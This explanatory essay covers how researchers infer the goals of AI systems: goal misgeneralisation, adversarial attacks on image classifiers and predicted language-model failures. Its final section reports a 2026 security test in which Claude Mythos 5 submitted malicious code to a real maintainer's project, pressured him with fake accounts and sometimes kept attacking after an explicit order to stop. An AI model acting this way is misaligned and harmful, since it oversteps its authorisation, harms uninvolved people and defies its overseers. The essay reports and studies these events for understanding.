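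Level 3 could identify the agent's goal, but it needs a check on the agent's skills. An agent trying to reach the end might stop at the chasm because it had never learned to double back. Shah and colleagues suggest treating a model as capable of a task if it can do the task well after a little extra training. An experimenter could train a copy of the agent to double back and see how quickly it learns. The ledges need a similar check, using levels where the way to the end leads over a ledge.

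Testing for more goals would take more levels. For example, an agent trying to get as far as possible from its starting point would get the same results in every test in the table as one heading for the right-hand end. Starting the agent close to that end would distinguish the two goals. As with the odds for the robot in the corridor, a result can favour one listed goal over another without being evidence against a goal that nobody thought of.

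Some agents also behave in ways that none of the listed goals describes well. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples, which increased its reward, and avoid monsters, which reduced it. Shields gave no reward but destroyed any monster that touched the agent. The agent trained on 25-step games in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step games, it usually destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. But it didn't always prioritise shields, so neither "collect shields" nor "collect shields when there are monsters" describes its behaviour well. Agents trained on 100-step games, which included quiet periods, didn't have this problem.

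### Preferences and mistakes

Even testing the CoinRun agent on every possible level would leave its goal ambiguous. It might be heading skilfully for the end of the level, or it might be trying to reach the coin but wrong about where coins are. To infer a goal from behaviour, an observer has to assume something about the agent's mistakes.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this difficulty is general. They model an agent as a reward function *R*, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, π = *p*(*R*).

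Any reward function at all is compatible with any policy. The proof takes one line: whatever *R* is, there is a planner that ignores it and outputs π. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three extreme explanations that fit every agent, including the one in CoinRun:

- The agent has no preferences, and its planner always produces these moves.
- It values exactly the move it makes in each situation, and its planner picks the most valuable move.
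- It dislikes exactly the move it makes in each situation, and its planner picks the worst move.

A sensible explanation of an agent's behaviour also has an opposite that fits equally well. An agent that tries to reach the end of the level and plans well would make the same moves as one that tries to avoid the end and plans equally badly.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they show that choosing the simplest doesn't help here. Turning an explanation into its mirror image takes only two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. The three extreme explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, because every explanation must contain enough information to generate the policy, and a few more instructions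 turn the policy into any of the three.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one that makes any chosen explanation very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the explanation a sensible person would give is more complicated than the extreme ones, but they argue for this without proving it.

Their observer knows nothing about the planner but already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, so further experiments would add nothing. They were writing about how machines might learn what people want, and conclude that a machine would need assumptions about which preferences are plausible or what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share such assumptions, because they often agree about each other's mistakes.

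The mirror image implies the same moves in every level, so anyone who only wants to predict the CoinRun agent can ignore it. The choice of goal matters when somebody uses the goal for something other than prediction. A competent assistant that pursued the mirror-image goal on the agent's behalf would keep the agent away from the end of the level.

### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows all of the agent's behaviour but not its goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider nearly the reverse, an observer who knows the goal but has watched the agent in only some environments. They assume that the agent acts on a model of cause and effect that correctly predicts the results of its decisions in the training environment, and that the agent chooses whatever it expects to work best.

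Their main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments. We can picture their numbers as five equally common types of patient, whom neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart. The AI's developers want to use it on people who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to the same value:

| Patient type | Blood pressure already at that value? | Treatment A | Treatment B |
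|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Fails | Works |
| 2 | No | Fails | Works |
| 3 | No | Works | Fails |
| 4 | Yes | Works | Works |
| 5 | No | Fails | Fails |

In training, B works for three types and A for two, so the AI chooses B. The second drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, and B works for one more of these than A does. But training doesn't show how the other three types respond once their blood pressure changes. The AI might expect all three to respond only to B, in which case B would work for four more types than A overall. Or it might expect them to respond only to A, in which case A would work for two more types than B. Both expectations fit its training perfectly, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

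In examples like this, the observer can predict the choice of B only if B's lead among the familiar patient types is larger than the number of unfamiliar types. If seven of ten types are familiar, a lead of four is enough, because the other three could not overturn it. Bellot and colleagues also show that the range of possible choices narrows if the observer has watched the agent in several environments or knows something about what causes what.

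The coin was never in the middle of a level during the original training, so by this reasoning all the evidence about CoinRun comes from unfamiliar situations, where the agent could do anything. Predicting its behaviour there requires further assumptions, such as that the game's physics will stay the same or that networks tend to learn some rules more readily than others.

Prediction is harder if the goal is uncertain. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own notion of recovery, which may differ from the one in the patients' records. Bellot and colleagues show that if the observer assumes nothing about how the two are related, no prediction is possible. If the observer assumes that the AI would count at least 90% of the recorded recoveries as recoveries, the observer can set limits again, but looser ones. By the AI's notion of recovery, A could then be ahead by as much as 64 percentage points,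 compared with 40 when the goal is known.

### Training that fits two goals

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) examine how the same uncertainty can arise from training. They call an environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are best for both in every training situation. Their lemma also assumes that in some new situation every policy that is best for the second goal does very badly by the first, and that the training method could produce any agent that performs perfectly in training. Under these conditions, the method may produce an agent that pursues the second goal in new situations.

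The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions. If training can produce any agent that succeeds, and some successful agents have the wrong goal, then training can produce an agent with the wrong goal. Correct feedback alone therefore cannot guarantee the intended goal. The lemma doesn't establish how likely a wrong goal is, and every real training method favours some successful agents over others.

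Friedl and colleagues apply it to honesty. Suppose engineers train a model to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and every label they give it is right. The model might learn to report whether the code is correct, or to predict what an engineer would say about it. These two strategies give different answers only when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, so nobody would know to correct the model.

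A single level with the coin elsewhere would break the exact tie that the lemma requires. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows that training needs more than that in practice. It separates levels into two kinds, depending on whether pursuing a proxy, such as the end of the level, is also best for the true goal. Suppose that it isn't in 1% of the training levels, and that an agent pursuing the proxy earns 0 in those levels and 1 in the rest. Its average is 0.99, so if training stops once an agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may stop with this one.

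The proposed remedy is to choose levels by regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and what the agent earned there. The agent in the example has a regret of 0 in most levels and 1 in the separating ones, so an adversary that looks for high regret will keep giving it separating levels until it learns the true goal. In theory, an agent whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the minimum can fall short of the best possible reward by at most 0.01 on any mixture of levels, however rare the separating ones were at first.

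Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze tasks. In two of them, agents given ordinary training pursued the proxy until about 10% of the levels separated it from the intended goal. In the third, about 1% was enough. So the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general threshold. Choosing levels by regret usually worked with fewer such levels. One version, which could calculate the best possible reward exactly and make small edits to existing levels, succeeded in all three tasks, even when as few as one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

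Outside a simple maze, researchers would have to estimate the best possible reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated it as the highest reward any agent had so far earned in the level. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training in their version of the keys-and-chests task, apparently because agents so rarely did well in the separating levels that the estimates were too low.

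The method is in effect an automatic search for separating tests, and nobody has to guess the proxy beforehand. But it requires a reward that is correct even in unusual levels, and either a set of levels that includes some separating ones or a way to generate them. High regret also shows only that the agent is failing at the intended goal. Learning what it is pursuing instead still requires comparing candidate goals.

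### Predicting a goal from training history

The lemma treats all successful agents as equally possible, but real training makes some more likely than others, perhaps predictably. Brown and Young had found that their maze agents behaved consistently enough for a single score per object to predict most of their choices. They next tried to predict those choices from each agent's training alone. They enlarged the group to 298 agents, some of which had trained with a worthless distractor in the maze, and tested them on all 276 pairings of 24 objects.

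Their method gives each colour and shape a value, and an object is worth the sum of the two. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the object's total reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version where that level is 2 and all features are equally easy to learn, an agent that trains first on a red cross and then on a red ring changes as follows:

| | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
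| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on the red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After training on the red ring | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

When the second stage begins, the red ring is already worth 1 because it is red. It needs only 1 more, which colour and shape share equally. If we then offer the agent a green cross and a green ring, it should prefer the cross, even though it trained most recently on a ring. If the training order is reversed, it should prefer the ring.

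Real agents showed all of these effects. Features from the first goal kept their value after the second stage, and a feature that the two goals shared became stronger and held back the learning of new ones. The full method also allows some features to be easier to learn than others. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the choices of agents with two stages better than the rival methods they tried. A method based only on the most recent goal did clearly worse. A method that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full method, so order apparently matters less overall than which objects the agent has trained on.

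These predictions are based on an agent's training rather than on the behaviour they are meant to explain, so they give an independent reason to think some of the goals that fit that behaviour are more probable than others.

However, Brown and Young knew which features could matter, since they had built every object from a colour and a shape. They used one kind of network and one training algorithm, and trained each agent only once. Their agents generally relied more on shape than on colour. In a similar test, Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite with an agent trained on a yellow diagonal line. When it chose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Researchers would probably have to measure such tendencies separately for each kind of agent.

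### Having a goal and behaving as if one had it

People who say that the CoinRun agent "wants" to reach the end of the level may mean only that assuming this goal is the best way to predict what it does. Shah and colleagues define goals in this sense, while Hubinger and colleagues also require an internal search. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't demonstrate such a search.

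The weaker claim, that the agent is heading for some destination, can still be wrong. Langosco and colleagues test it by comparing how well it predicts the agent's path with how well a fixed rule about what to do next predicts it. They tried this on paths they had generated themselves in a 20-by-20 grid. When a path led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, it was about 8 million times more probable under the destination explanation than under the fixed-rule explanation. When a path mostly wandered at random, as if the agent had lost its skill, the fixed-rule explanation did slightly better.

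The answer depends on which rules are in the comparison. The rules in the grid could respond only to the type of square directly in front of the traveller, which is a severe limitation. A rule that could respond to the whole screen, such as "run right and jump over obstacles", might predict the CoinRun agent very well. The test with the open wall therefore favours the explanation to which a goal adds least. An agent that doubled back around a chasm to reach the end would be stronger evidence of a goal, because it would be changing its movements to arrive at the same place.

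When people disagree about whether an agent has a goal, the thin claim can be tested directly. Before the experiment, each side writes down where it expects the agent to go in a set of new levels, including some that block its usual route. At least one set of predictions comes from a rule that mentions no goal. The test should use agents from several training runs, since any one of them could be a fluke. If the predictions based on a goal are clearly more accurate than those based on the rule, people have good reason to use the goal to predict behaviour in similar levels, but not in levels that differ in some other way.

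The stronger claim needs evidence from inside the network. An experimenter could look for a part that represents the agent's destination, and patch in its value from a level where the destination is somewhere else. If the agent then finds its way to the new place, taking detours where necessary, the part probably helps steer it. The experiment would need the usual controls for unnatural states and dormant pathways. A positive result would show only that the network represents a destination. To meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the network would also have to compare possible actions or plans by how well they lead to that destination.

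Finding something that looks like a preference inside a network is not enough to identify its goal, as the CoinRun agent shows. The agent was trained with two connected parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall and hardly changed when the researchers removed the coin. But the actor ran straight through the wall, so it would have been a mistake to conclude from the critic that the agent was trying to reach it.

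## What do adversarial and very unlikely inputs show about what was learned?

The researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun were testing for a goal they already had in mind. People looking for adversarial inputs usually search for anything that makes a model fail, and may not know why the inputs they find cause failures.

### How a small change alters a classifier's answer

Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues changed a photo of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference. A classifier that had recognised the panda in the original photo confidently labelled the altered one a gibbon.

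Such a change works because the attacker calculates which way to move each pixel. Suppose a classifier answers "gibbon" when a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values is above zero. Each pixel value lies between 0 and 1, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker moves every pixel by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. This raises the sum by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the attacker chose the directions at random, the effects would mostly cancel, and the sum would typically change by only about 0.01.

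A real network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but it behaves much like one when the changes are small enough. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, use a standard method of attack that relies on this:

1. Calculate how a slight change in each pixel would affect the classifier's error.
2. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error.
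3. Pull back any pixel that has moved further than a fixed limit.
4. Repeat with the new image.

The attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the error, using nearly the same calculation that training uses to adjust the weights and reduce the error. In one set of tests on photos, Stevinson and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 2 steps on a scale of 255.

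### Training on photos that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that failures on adversarial inputs often come from useful cues the network has learned. Training rewards only accuracy, so a faint texture that people can't see is as good a cue as a tail or ears if it predicts the label equally well. A useful cue is robust if it still predicts the label after an attacker makes the permitted changes, and fragile if those changes can reverse it.

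Their main experiment tested whether attacks use cues of this second kind:

1. Take a training photo, say of a dog, and choose a class at random, say "cat".
2. Calculate a small change that makes an ordinary classifier label the photo "cat".
3. Save the altered photo with the label "cat". To a person it still shows a dog, so the label looks wrong.
4. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new network on the altered photos alone.
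5. Test the new network on ordinary photos with correct labels.

In a second version, the wrong label depended on the original class, so that every dog might become a "cat" and every cat a "ship". The new networks had these accuracies on ordinary photos from two collections:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photos, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
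| Altered photos, fixed wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. With random labels, the visible animal barely helped predict the label during training, so the second network had to learn from the small changes. It learned to recognise real cats, so the changes must have included patterns that ordinary photos of cats also contain. If they had only exploited a quirk of the first network, the second could not have learned anything about real cats from them.

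The version with fixed labels is an even harder test, because the visible animal predicted the label perfectly in training. A network that relied on the visible animal would call every ordinary dog a cat and score about zero. The network scored 43.7%, so it had learned the fragile cues even though an obvious visible cue was available.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the fragile cues by constructing photos that contained mainly the cues used by a network trained to resist attacks. An ordinary network trained on these photos did well on normal test photos and resisted attacks fairly well. When they built the photos from an ordinary network's cues instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance to attacks.

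The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepts that these cues are more than noise in a particular training set. It also describes an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would give each one. They did much better than chance on most images, so people may be able to perceive some of what networks respond to.

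### Attacks that teach a new network nothing

Preetum Nakkiran replied in "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too". He constructed attacks that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and found that training on them did not produce a good classifier. These attacks apparently exploited quirks of that network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and say their experiment shows that fragile cues cause some but not all adversarial failures.

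Another critic, Gabriel Goh, pointed out that the small changes may also slightly strengthen visible cues. He found that a network could get a little accuracy from this alone when the labels were random. This effect doesn't explain the result with fixed labels, because in that case the visible cues favoured the wrong answer.

The replies give researchers a useful test, which is to train a new network on a set of attacks. If the network learns about ordinary photos from them, the attacks contain cues that are useful on those photos. If it doesn't, the attacks may reveal only a weakness of the network they came from.

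### Interference between stored features

Other researchers trace some attacks to the way a network stores information. Each layer's state is a list of numbers, or dimensions, and a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions by making features share them, which is called superposition. Features that share dimensions can interfere with each other, though this does little harm while few features are present at once.

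Suppose a network has to recognise four classes using two numbers. The first is the evidence for a cat minus the evidence for a ship, and the second is the evidence for a dog minus the evidence for a truck. The network uses the first number as its score for "cat" and the second as its score for "dog", and reverses their signs to score "ship" and "truck". An attacker then changes the evidence in a photo by no more than 0.04 for each class:

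| | Cat | Dog | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the original | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Network's scores | **0.60** | 0.50 | −0.60 | −0.50 |
| Evidence after the attack | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Network's scores | 0.52 | **0.54** | −0.52 | −0.54 |

The photo still contains more evidence of a cat than of anything else, but the network now classifies it as "dog". A trace of ship changed the result by lowering the score for "cat". If each class had its own number, the same attack would have failed, with "cat" scoring 0.56 and "dog" 0.54.

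Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks of this kind on artificial data, where they could work out the correct answer after any change. When every class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct one. When classes had to share, the researchers could calculate the best attack from the network's weights. To turn class *j* into class *k*, the attacker should change each input in proportion to

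**v**<sub>*i*</sub> · (**w**<sub>*k*</sub> − **w**<sub>*j*</sub>)

where **v**<sub>*i*</sub> is the direction in which the network stores input *i*, and **w**<sub>*j*</sub> and **w**<sub>*k*</sub> are the directions it uses to score the two classes. For turning a cat into a dog in our example, this gives −1 for cat, 1 for dog, 1 for ship and −1 for truck. The attack in the table follows this pattern, except that the evidence for a truck can't fall below zero.

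The attacks the researchers found by search pointed in almost the same direction as the calculated ones. The average similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and a random attack scores about 0.

Interference can also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When classes appeared independently in the training data, networks with different random seeds learned different arrangements of features, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When the data strongly constrained which classes appeared together, the networks learned almost identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

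The evidence from real photos is less complete. Stevinson and colleagues forced an image classifier to represent ten classes in two dimensions, and used its weights to predict how an attack would affect the classes it wasn't aimed at. The predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effects, but this fell to 0.16 when the network had ten dimensions. The two-dimensional network was also less accurate, at 59% compared with 89% for the ten-dimensional one. However, the researchers also trained networks without this bottleneck and penalised large weights more heavily, which makes networks use fewer dimensions. This raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

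*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as superposition formed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that training small networks to resist attacks reduced their superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they had only indirect signs of superposition and no way to change it to see whether the classifier became more robust. Their title is therefore stronger than their evidence, and they acknowledge that there may be other causes.

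The two accounts disagree about where fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues treat it as a property of cues in the data, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how each stores it. But both can be true of the same attack. The attack in our example added a little real evidence of a dog as well as the trace of ship, so a new network trained on many such photos might learn something true about dogs. Gorton and Lewis explain the result of Ilyas and colleagues similarly.

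Evidence of a dog affects the network's answers to ordinary photos too, but a trace of ship affects its choice between "cat" and "dog" only in mixtures that ordinary photos rarely contain. An attack that depends on such a mixture reveals how the network stores its features, but very little about which cues it normally relies on.

### Predicting where language models will fail

Researchers can also predict failures from a model's training objective, without searching for them. Language models are trained mainly to predict the next word of internet text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that this should make models better at common tasks than at equally simple rare ones, and better at producing likely text than unlikely text, even when only one answer is correct.

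One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy". Anyone who can decode one can decode the other. But suppose a model is slightly unsure of its decoding. By Bayes' theorem,

P(answer | code) ∝ P(code | answer) × P(answer)

Suppose a model is decoding "bjy", which stands for "owl", and treats that code as nine times more probable if the word is "owl" than if it is "own". After "Are they now building a bridge of their", "own" might be 100 times more probable than "owl". The combined odds are then 100 to 9, or about 11 to 1, in favour of the wrong word. With perfect decoding, "own" would have a probability of zero and the preceding words would make no difference.

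GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did write "own" when the correct answer was "owl". In a set of sentences with one such unlikely word, it gave the likelier word more often than the correct one. Its accuracy in the main tests followed the same pattern:

| Test of GPT-4 in 2023 | Common task or likely answer | Rare task or unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 into a likely or unlikely sentence | 51% | 13% |
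| Reverse a list of words to give a likely or unlikely sentence | 97% | 53% |
| Decode a shift of 3 or a shift of 2 | 76% | 2% |
| Join the first or second letters of a list of words | 76% | 3% |
| Sort words into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order | 80% | 32% |

Difficulty does not explain these gaps well. A shift of 2 takes less counting than a shift of 3, but people use a shift of 3 more often, and Julius Caesar made it famous. McCoy and colleagues also compared sorting words with sorting numbers. In a large sample of web text, "alphabetical order" was about 150 times as common as its reverse, while "ascending order" and "descending order" differed by a factor of only 1.5. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions (82% and 80% accuracy).

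When GPT-4 could hardly decode a cipher, it sometimes produced a famous quotation. Given a sentence about a professor of humanities, encoded with a shift of 10, it answered "To be or not to be". We would expect this if it could extract almost no information from the encoded text and fell back on text that was likely regardless of the input.

One exception was that GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, although 13 was by far the most common in the web text. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from their sample. That is plausible but hard to check without access to the training text.

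### Later models on the same tests

These accuracies are out of date. In a version of the study published a year later, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), Claude 3 could decode some rare shifts well, though it still did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave some of the same tests to OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. The model joined the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with GPT-4's 3%. But its accuracy in decoding ciphers still ranged from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely.

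In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), the reasoning model o4-mini did much better than GPT-4o, especially on the Atbash cipher, which reverses the alphabet and is rarer in training text than shift ciphers. It still did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, so reasoning training is not the only way to improve. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy usually fell from the first letter of an answer to the third. Accuracy stayed level only for English words with a shift of 3, which suggests that the model had memorised that case.

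None of this shows how large the gap is in the strongest reasoning models of 2026. Even a perfect score would not prove that the gap had closed. For example, o1-preview joined second letters about as accurately as first letters, but it generated far more text for the second letters. The rare task was apparently still harder for it, although the extra work prevented errors.

*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure a model's bias without waiting for mistakes. It gives small models random strings of letters and asks which shift produced them. The strings contain no message, so all 26 possible shifts (including zero) are equally plausible, and a consistent preference for some of them must come from the model.

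### The influence of training and the pursuit of a goal

These failures are good evidence that the probability of a piece of text affects a model's answers, but they don't support the further claim that the model is trying to predict text.

McCoy and colleagues call their approach "teleological", meaning based on goals, but by "goal" they mean the task that developers trained the system to do. They compare the effects of that task to human back pain, which some biologists attribute to our descent from animals that walked on four legs. Back pain may be evidence of that descent, but it doesn't show that people are trying to walk on all fours.

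The same errors would appear in systems with other goals. Someone typing up a muffled recording might write "own" for "owl" despite trying hard to be accurate. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models the probabilities of text would probably be sensitive to those probabilities, whatever its training objective. They also don't claim that a language model multiplies the two probabilities in Bayes' theorem. If a model whose goal was prediction and one whose only goal was to help its user would make the same mistake about equally often, seeing it barely changes the odds of which model we have.

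Testing for a goal requires a model that clearly has the skill to do what the user asked, as in the experiments on goal misgeneralisation. Copying text comes closer to meeting this requirement than decoding it does. McCoy and colleagues cite a study in which models asked to repeat a sentence containing a typo often corrected it. A model that can write the corrected sentence can probably also copy the original, so the failure looks less like a lack of skill. But a helpful assistant might also correct a typo. An experimenter could tell the model to keep the typo, check that it can copy similar errors in random strings, and see whether it still corrects the sentence. Even if it did, a strong habit would explain the result as well as a goal would.

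### Failures predicted in advance and failures found by search

McCoy and colleagues distinguish their method from two ways of searching for inputs that produce bad answers. White-box attacks use the model's weights, as in the attacks on image classifiers, while black-box attacks use only the model's answers. McCoy and colleagues instead consider how the model was trained, which they compare to studying the factory where the box was made.

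A long enough search for failures will find one by luck, just as comparing a damaged model with 20 syndromes can turn up a match by luck. If a model errs at random on one input in a million, a search through ten million inputs will almost certainly find an error. But if a researcher names 100 inputs in advance and the model fails on 40 of them, chance is not a plausible explanation.

Advance predictions, like the one about which naming errors a damaged LLaVA would share with patients, can also be wrong. If GPT-4 had decoded a shift of 2 as accurately as a shift of 3, that would have been evidence against the idea that common tasks are easier. A successful prediction also gives a reason to expect trouble with rare tasks that weren't tested.

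Even so, researchers can gradually move from testing a prediction to searching for a result that confirms it. When o1-preview did about equally well on the common and rare tasks, McCoy and colleagues made two of the tests harder. They had it sort words that all began with "i", and decode less likely sentences with shifts of 12 and 13. The accuracy gap between common and rare tasks reappeared in both tests. Making the tests harder was reasonable because a model that gets nearly everything right can't show a difference in accuracy. But if they had kept making the tests harder until a gap appeared, the result would have been much weaker evidence for the prediction.

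Prediction finds only the failures that a theory suggests. Probably nobody would have guessed, without first running a calculation, that adding a faint pattern to a photo of a panda could make an image classifier label it a gibbon. Search is therefore better for discovering unexpected failures, and prediction is better for testing explanations of them. Stevinson and colleagues combined the two when they calculated an attack from a network's weights and checked it against the attacks they had found by search. Someone who finds a strange failure in a language model can similarly name the suspected cue, write new inputs with and without it, and only then run the model.

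## Does a language model's misconduct show an aim, a misunderstanding or noise?

Researchers can test a suspected cause of a strange failure by changing it and seeing whether the failure goes away. In 2026 investigators used this method on language models that had attacked real computer systems. They wanted to know whether a model had been pursuing something its users didn't want, had misunderstood its situation, or varied so much between runs that it sometimes misbehaved for no stable reason.

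These three explanations predict different results when investigators replay the episode. If the model misunderstood something, correcting the misunderstanding should end the misconduct. If the model has an aim, it should continue after the correction and try another method if the first is blocked. If the cause is noise, the misconduct should appear in some replays but not others, even under identical conditions.

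### An attack during a security test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could break into simulated computer networks to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. It deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of them a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions UK AISI counted. Those 17 actions came from nine of the model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

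In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attack did no real-world harm.

During the attack, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, which suggested a misunderstanding. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI's researchers were still unsure in August how far the model "believed it was in a fictional test scenario".

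The test itself had faults. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the instructions for some challenges prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. In 7 of 10 runs with these instructions, Mythos 5 tried the prohibited route anyway. Cyber Daily reports that AISI thought tasks with no apparent solution had pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. This may explain why a model looked for unusual routes, but not why it took one that involved deceiving a stranger when it could have left the task unsolved.

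### Replays with corrected facts

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the worst run just before the model submitted the malicious code. A model can process only so much text at once, so on long tasks it periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The AISI researchers edited this summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI model simulated the computer's responses, so nothing reached the real internet.

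They began by replacing misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then made up to 16 corrections, some of which removed supposed clues that the maintainer was fictional. Others added facts:

- The model was connected to the live public internet.
- It had found the accounts through its own searches, and the task never mentioned them.
- No computer in the exercise used the maintainer's software, so the attack could not lead to the flag.
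- The maintainer was not an authorised target.
- The attack would affect real people.

Mythos 5 attacked just as often no matter how many corrections the summary contained. With all 16, it continued the attack in 25 out of 25 replays. The researchers also gave the model the same summaries and asked it about the situation instead of letting it continue the task. From about four corrections on, it answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. The model could evidently draw the right conclusion from the summary, so a simple misunderstanding does not easily explain the attacks.

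The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", in which they told the model that the accounts belonged to real outsiders and ordered it to undo what it had already done to them. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues rightly find this concerning. But attacks fell from 25 to 3, so a direct order usually stopped an attack that 16 relevant corrections had not. Whatever kept the model going was therefore not an aim that reliably overrode instructions. With so few replays, the true rate after the order could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

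The corrected summary still listed the attack among the next steps, so a model that followed its own plan would have continued. The earlier harmful steps were in the record too. These replays therefore show how hard it was to stop Mythos 5 once it had started, but they show much less about why it started.

### Knowing and not asking

Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models. Six often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people, and the seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

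These models' answers don't show that they knowingly harmed people, because the answers and the attacks came from separate runs. Asking a model about harm can prompt it to consider harm when it otherwise would not have. Similarly, a driver who has blocked a fire exit may agree when asked that this is dangerous, without having thought about it while parking. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the others, the model may never have considered harm, which would be carelessness rather than an aim to do harm or a false belief about the maintainer.

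### Reasons that all point the same way

When the AISI researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for answering no. In 90% of its answers, it cited a project file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 17%, it argued that a real exercise would never permit an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This assumes that the attack was permitted, which was in question. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

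The researchers compiled 15 types of invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They see this as a sign of motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion that would let the model continue influences how it reads the evidence. But the one-sidedness alone is weak support for this, because the maintainer was real, and anyone who honestly believed otherwise would also have had to rely on bad reasons.

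A later experiment is more convincing. In the 25 replays with all 16 corrections, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. As the attack went on, the model answered more often that the maintainer was simulated. An AI grader reviewed what the model had learned in the meantime and found that the new evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays, made no difference in six, and supported a link in one. An honest mistake should become less common as evidence against it builds up, and random errors should not drift in one direction. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

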